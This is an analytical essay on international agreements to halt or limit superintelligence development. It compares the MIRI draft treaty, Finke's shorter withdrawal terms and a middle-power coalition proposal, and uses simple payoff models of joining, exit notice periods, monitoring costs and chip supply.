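| 1 | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips |
| 2 | They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs |
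| 3 | They lead negotiations on limits and test ways of checking how chips are used |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect |
| 5 | Members use the pause to work on safety and on AI's social and political effects |
| 6 | They develop superintelligence with the safeguards they have found |

Other countries could start making similar disclosures at the second stage and commitments at the third, well before they had to accept any limits. The early stages require little of governments, and a government that has seen the monitoring work should be more confident that it would catch a rival cheating. But governments can also stop after those stages.

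The US-China dialogue of 2026 resembles parts of the first two stages. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that in May the US treasury secretary announced plans for a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Such a protocol would restrict who can get the models, not how capable they become. Neither government is known to notify the other of its training runs.

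### What members gain and outsiders lose

Under the MIRI draft, only members may own or make AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members can normally buy chips from one another but would not normally sell them to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because a state could join, build factories and then leave. Even a sale between members needs the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider how likely the buyer is to withdraw. A new member could therefore get chips but might still depend on others to make them.

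Under the chip rule, outsiders can still get computing power in one way, by renting monitored chips in member countries over the internet, unless members later forbid it. For a state with modest needs, renting may be almost as good as owning chips, so the rule hardly lowers w, the state's payoff as an outsider. Forbidding rentals would put more pressure on that state, but would also give it more reason to look for unmonitored chips.

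In a later post about states that stay out, MIRI proposes further incentives. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. Members would also ban AI services from non-member countries and restrict those countries' access to raw materials for the AI supply chain.

The draft's harshest measures are called protective actions. If credible evidence shows that a state is developing superintelligence or is about to start, any member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that attacks must state its aims publicly and stop once the threat is gone, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The treaty's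 council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Protective actions can target members as well as outsiders, so they are not a penalty for staying out. They threaten states that stay out in order to race, but matter little to states with no plans to develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because Iran was a member of the NPT at the time and its lawmakers have since proposed leaving.

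### How membership and reluctance spread

Members have to watch outsiders for secret AI projects, and MIRI expects the cost of this to put off some states, especially at the beginning. Suppose there are twenty countries, watching each outsider costs 1 a year, and members share the cost equally:

| Members | Outsiders to watch | Annual cost to each member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
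| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

Each new member reduces the number of countries to monitor and shares the cost of monitoring, so joining becomes cheaper as the coalition grows. Splitting this cost equally would be hardest on small countries, which have smaller economies and less intelligence infrastructure. MIRI therefore expects the United States and China to do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs most. Under the draft, council members would also fund the coalition's entire regular budget. Small states would still have to find and register the large chip clusters in their territory.

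Reluctance can spread in the same way. Companies in outside countries avoid the costs of complying, so they can undercut companies in member countries. MIRI expects the companies that lose business to lobby their governments against joining. Companies already outside would lobby too, because they could profit hugely from getting close to superintelligence without having to pay for a catastrophe. Even responsible companies would then worry about competing with them. Each refusal gives other states more reason to refuse, and a coalition that starts badly may struggle to recover. The proposed ban on outsiders' AI services would protect companies' sales within member countries but not elsewhere.

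MIRI describes a similar danger. If an outsider gets close to superintelligence, members that have their own chips and doubt that anyone can stop the outsider may leave the agreement and race as well.

MIRI proposes to restrain countries outside the treaty by controlling the supply of chips. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink over time. If the United States, China and their close allies were all members, almost nobody else could make advanced replacements. The argument is good if those countries join, but much weaker without China, which is building its own chip industry. MIRI also thinks that a country with few chips would need many years of research to compensate with better algorithms, though it would need less time if algorithms improved as fast as the higher estimates in the opening section suggest.

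### Why two rivals would start

The plan depends on the United States and China taking the first step. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act, since even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from other technologies.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) supports this answer with examples of enemies that joined forces against a greater threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI expects an AI halt to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP.

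MIRI thinks a defensive alliance is a better model for its agreement than the NPT, partly because the agreement would restrict the leading states too. MIRI also doubts that threats would deter everyone who hopes to win the race, so members would have to make unsafe development impossible, much as allies set out to defeat an enemy. Finally, wartime allies plan for what comes next, as the Allies did when they designed a new financial system at Bretton Woods while they were still fighting. MIRI similarly wants members to spend the halt solving the problems that made the halt necessary.

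The comparison explains why rivals might cooperate once they see the same threat, but not how they would come to see it. MIRI acknowledges the possible objection that the threat from AI isn't clear, external or possible to defeat, and it expects the danger to become clearer with time. Churchill was responding to an invasion that had already happened, but a similarly clear sign of danger from AI might come too late.

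The wartime allies also had an enemy outside their alliance. Under an AI agreement, each founder could, by continuing its research in secret, create the danger that the agreement is meant to prevent. The founders would need to inspect each other much more closely than wartime allies do. MIRI's answer is convincing for two governments that already fear superintelligence more than they fear each other and can check what the other is doing, but it gives other governments little reason to start an agreement.

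### How exit terms affect the decision to enter

The MIRI draft has no end date. As under the NPT, a member may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During those months it must destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them abroad to a place the council approves. It can still face protective actions after leaving.

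Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one state's departure could lead others to leave and race to develop AI. They also mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's computing clusters.

On these terms, a state that joins and later leaves ends up with fewer chips than if it had never joined. A state with no large clusters risks nothing, while the United States and China risk the most. The terms could therefore deter the two states the agreement needs, although each might also refuse to join unless it was hard for the other to leave. It is also unclear who would make a superpower hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues point out that even North Korea kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

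Finke would make leaving easier. He expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other areas of policy, so he thinks they will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out and will be more likely to violate one that restricts them too much. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a member could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

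Finke bases the four months on how quickly an outsider might catch up. He imagines a state that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. He argues that members should be free to resume development in time to stay ahead. The largest data centres are planned to take at least 12 months to build, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, so he uses the shorter figure.

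The calculation assumes that members notice the project immediately. If they took two months to discover the construction site, they would still be bound for two months after the data centre opened. Finke also assumes that construction will not get faster and that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion.

Four months is fairly short for a treaty. Finke reports that it falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements. The following are among the treaties that he and Scher and colleagues discuss:

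| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| New START, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| START I | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year, and a state at war stays bound until the war ends |
| MIRI draft | 1 year, with dismantling |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, after which the treaty ended for everyone |

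A longer notice period can deter a state from joining. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to a state, but there is a 25% chance that an outsider starts to catch up. The state would then want to leave, and would lose 1 for each month of notice. With four months' notice, it expects 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 from joining. With 12 months' notice, it expects 2 − 0.25 × 12 = −1, so it doesn't join if staying out is worth 0.

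However, a short notice period also lets rivals leave quickly, which makes their promises less valuable. If that reduced the agreement's value from 2 to below 1, the state would refuse the four-month terms too. A shorter period therefore attracts only states that worry more about being unable to leave quickly than about rivals leaving.

Finke and MIRI disagree mainly about how to respond when an outsider approaches the frontier. Finke would let members leave so they can stay ahead, while MIRI would have them remain in the treaty and stop the outsider. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. Even without one, a state might be able to claim a right to leave under general treaty law, for example after a fundamental, unforeseen change in circumstances.

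### Starting with the middle powers

The proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI starts from what middle powers can expect if they do nothing. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, argues that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, until one superpower can dominate everyone else. It also argues that middle powers cannot win this race and that none can reliably stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding chips or chipmaking machines, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten war, but the threat would be hard to believe because it is so extreme and its trigger would be vague.

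The remaining strategy, which the authors call the Vassal's Wager, is for a middle power to ally itself with one superpower and hope that its ally wins, keeps superintelligence under control, and respects the middle power's independence. The authors think most middle powers would do better to act together to prevent any state from building superintelligence.

Other analysts are less pessimistic about the alternatives. Forethought advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and keep some leverage by building factories, robots and semiconductors. For leverage, it also advises nuclear-armed middle powers to maintain forces that could survive a first strike. Chatham House describes aligning fully with one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends keeping a choice between the United States and China while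 preserving valuable ties to both. If any of these strategies works reasonably well, a middle power would fare much better outside a treaty than Conjecture and ControlAI assume.

Members of this agreement would accept limits and monitoring like those in the MIRI draft. They would also stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. The agreement would list dangerous steps in AI research and the penalty for each. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, then complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so that a superpower could not blame and punish just one of them. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

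The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The authors think this is enough to put real pressure on a superpower, and that it could be reached without a superpower joining. Early signatories would not have to impose penalties before then, when the penalties would be too weak to work and might provoke retaliation.

This threshold measures population and income, but the coalition would most need control over chips. A coalition could have 20% of the world's people and income without including any important chip supplier. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by basing its threshold on consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

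### How the superpowers would be drawn in

Conjecture and ControlAI expect trade restrictions to put more pressure on outsiders as more states join, as with the ozone treaty's trade ban. Eventually, one superpower might see that joining the coalition could severely weaken its rival. The rival would then face isolation from most of the world economy and have good reason to join too.

Whether economic pressure is enough depends on timing, according to the paper. It might be enough while superintelligence seems distant. But a superpower that believes it can build superintelligence within a few years may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. Even full isolation might then fail, and the coalition would have to consider more extreme measures, presumably including force. One author thinks sanctions could at least slow the superpowers' projects and give middle powers time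 to prepare for military deterrence.

The nearest precedent for middle powers acting alone is REAIM, a series of summits they started on the responsible military use of AI. Its documents are not binding, and it offers only weak evidence. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's document in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second in 2024, including the United States but not China. According to RSIS (2026), neither superpower endorsed the third, and by late February 2026 only 40 countries had. The superpowers' absence may not explain the fall, because support rose in 2024 without China and the documents differed. Forty endorsements still suggest that many states will act without a superpower when doing so requires little of them.

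### Picking off early joiners one by one

The proposal assumes that members will share the burden of any retaliation. Critics reply that the United States could make a separate offer or threat to each member. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that greatly rewards defection. He adds that middle powers are already overstretched and will not want to use their leverage for a global mission.

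Suppose ten middle powers have signed an agreement that needs eight of them to take effect and would be worth 2 units to each, or 20 in total. A superpower that wants to stop it needs to win over only three. It would never have to offer them more than 2 each, or 6 in total, and the other seven would get nothing. It might offer much less, because a state that expects the agreement to fail anyway has little to lose by accepting a small favour.

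The United States may already be applying pressure of this kind for a different purpose. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, a draft American letter about Pax Silica, the supply-chain group, urged countries to "choose deliberately" on AI and warned that they could not combine membership with initiatives whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not find out when the United States would send the letter or whether the text would change. If the United States applied the same rule to a restriction agreement, Pax Silica members that supply chips would have to choose between the group and the agreement.

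One of the proposal's authors has accepted that this is a good objection and that the first version does not address it. He suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example, a penalty of 5 would raise the price of each defection from 2 to 7, and the total from 6 to 21. But the penalty could bind states only once the agreement took effect at the 20% threshold, which is meant to protect early signatories from having to sanction a superpower too soon. Before then, a superpower could get signatories to defect without exposing them to any penalty.

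The authors mainly answer that governments would have to be convinced of the danger. Leaders might turn down bribes if they think a superpower with superintelligence will take away their country's independence even if all goes well. MIRI gives much the same answer about the United States and China, but here many more governments would have to be convinced, and most of them depend on a superpower for trade or defence. Leicht and the authors therefore disagree more about how bad the future looks for a middle power that stays on good terms with Washington than about how an alliance works.

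### The same superpower under both proposals

The same state can meet the joining condition under one proposal and fail it under the other. For a superpower, we can reuse Aarne and Petrie's example from the previous section, in which mutual restraint is worth 1 to each superpower, winning the race is worth 1.5, and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe.

Under the MIRI draft, the two superpowers join together, so the earlier results apply. Evenly matched superpowers join if they trust the monitoring, while a leader with an 80% chance of winning stays out unless it receives something extra.

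Under the middle-power proposal, one superpower may have to join while its rival is still racing. It would then lose the race and receive a payoff of 0, so it stays out unless the coalition's penalties lower its payoff from racing by at least 0.675, the amount it would expect from an even race. Once it has joined, its rival could get 1.35 by racing alone or 1 by joining, so a penalty of 0.35 is enough to bring the rival in. If complete isolation lowers a superpower's payoff by 1, and smaller coalitions impose proportionally smaller penalties, the coalition must account for about two-thirds of the first superpower's foreign trade to bring it in. If winning is worth 3 instead of 1.5, even complete isolation is not enough.

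A much smaller coalition could still help the superpowers reach an agreement with each other. Suppose it accounts for 20% of the leader's foreign trade, and its penalties lower the leader's payoff from racing from 1.08 to 0.88. The leader then prefers a joint pause with its rival. Middle powers might therefore achieve more by penalizing the superpowers for refusing a deal like MIRI's than by trying to make either of them join alone.

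### A chip-supplying state

The two proposals differ most for a state that supplies chips. Suppose it sells chips worth 6 each year to one superpower, 4 to the other and 2 to all other states combined. A buyer that joins the agreement halves its purchases, and members trade chips only with one another. If the supplier joins, monitoring costs it 1.

| Buyers already in the agreement | Supplier receives as a member | Supplier receives as an outsider | Gain from joining |
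|---|---|---|---|
| Both superpowers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The other states only | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| The other states and the larger superpower buyer | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Everyone | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Under the MIRI draft (first row), the supplier follows its main customers into the agreement. Under the early middle-power coalition (second row), joining costs the supplier nearly all its sales, even before any retaliation. This is a serious difficulty for the middle-power proposal because the coalition needs chip suppliers to put pressure on the superpowers, but suppliers have a commercial reason to join only after the superpowers have.

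A supplier also has a reason to join early that most small states lack, because it could delay the superpowers' projects by withholding chips. Some of the added safety would therefore depend on its own decision. In the example, it would join at the start if that delay were worth more than 10 to it. Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might do it anyway. The delay would end if the superpowers built their own supply chains.

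### A state with little compute

A state with little compute would give up almost nothing by joining the MIRI agreement, because it has no large training runs to stop and few chips to register. In return, it could buy chips and might get technical help. The gain is probably small, since the agreement makes the state safer whether or not it joins, and it could rent computing power as an outsider. But even a small gain could be enough reason to join. Its main reason to hesitate may be that the United States and China could later change the rules without its consent.

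The same state would give up much more by joining an early middle-power coalition. It would have to restrict imports of American and Chinese AI services, which are probably the best available, and perhaps join sanctions against two of its largest trading partners. The coalition might have few AI chips to offer in return. Staying out looks better until the coalition includes a major chip supplier or a superpower.

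A large population would also give such a state more bargaining power under the middle-power proposal. That agreement cannot take effect until its members have 20% of the world's people, and India alone has almost that share. A populous country could therefore demand large concessions from the coalition for joining, or from a superpower for staying out. MIRI's agreement could work almost as well without that country if it had few chips and no frontier developers.
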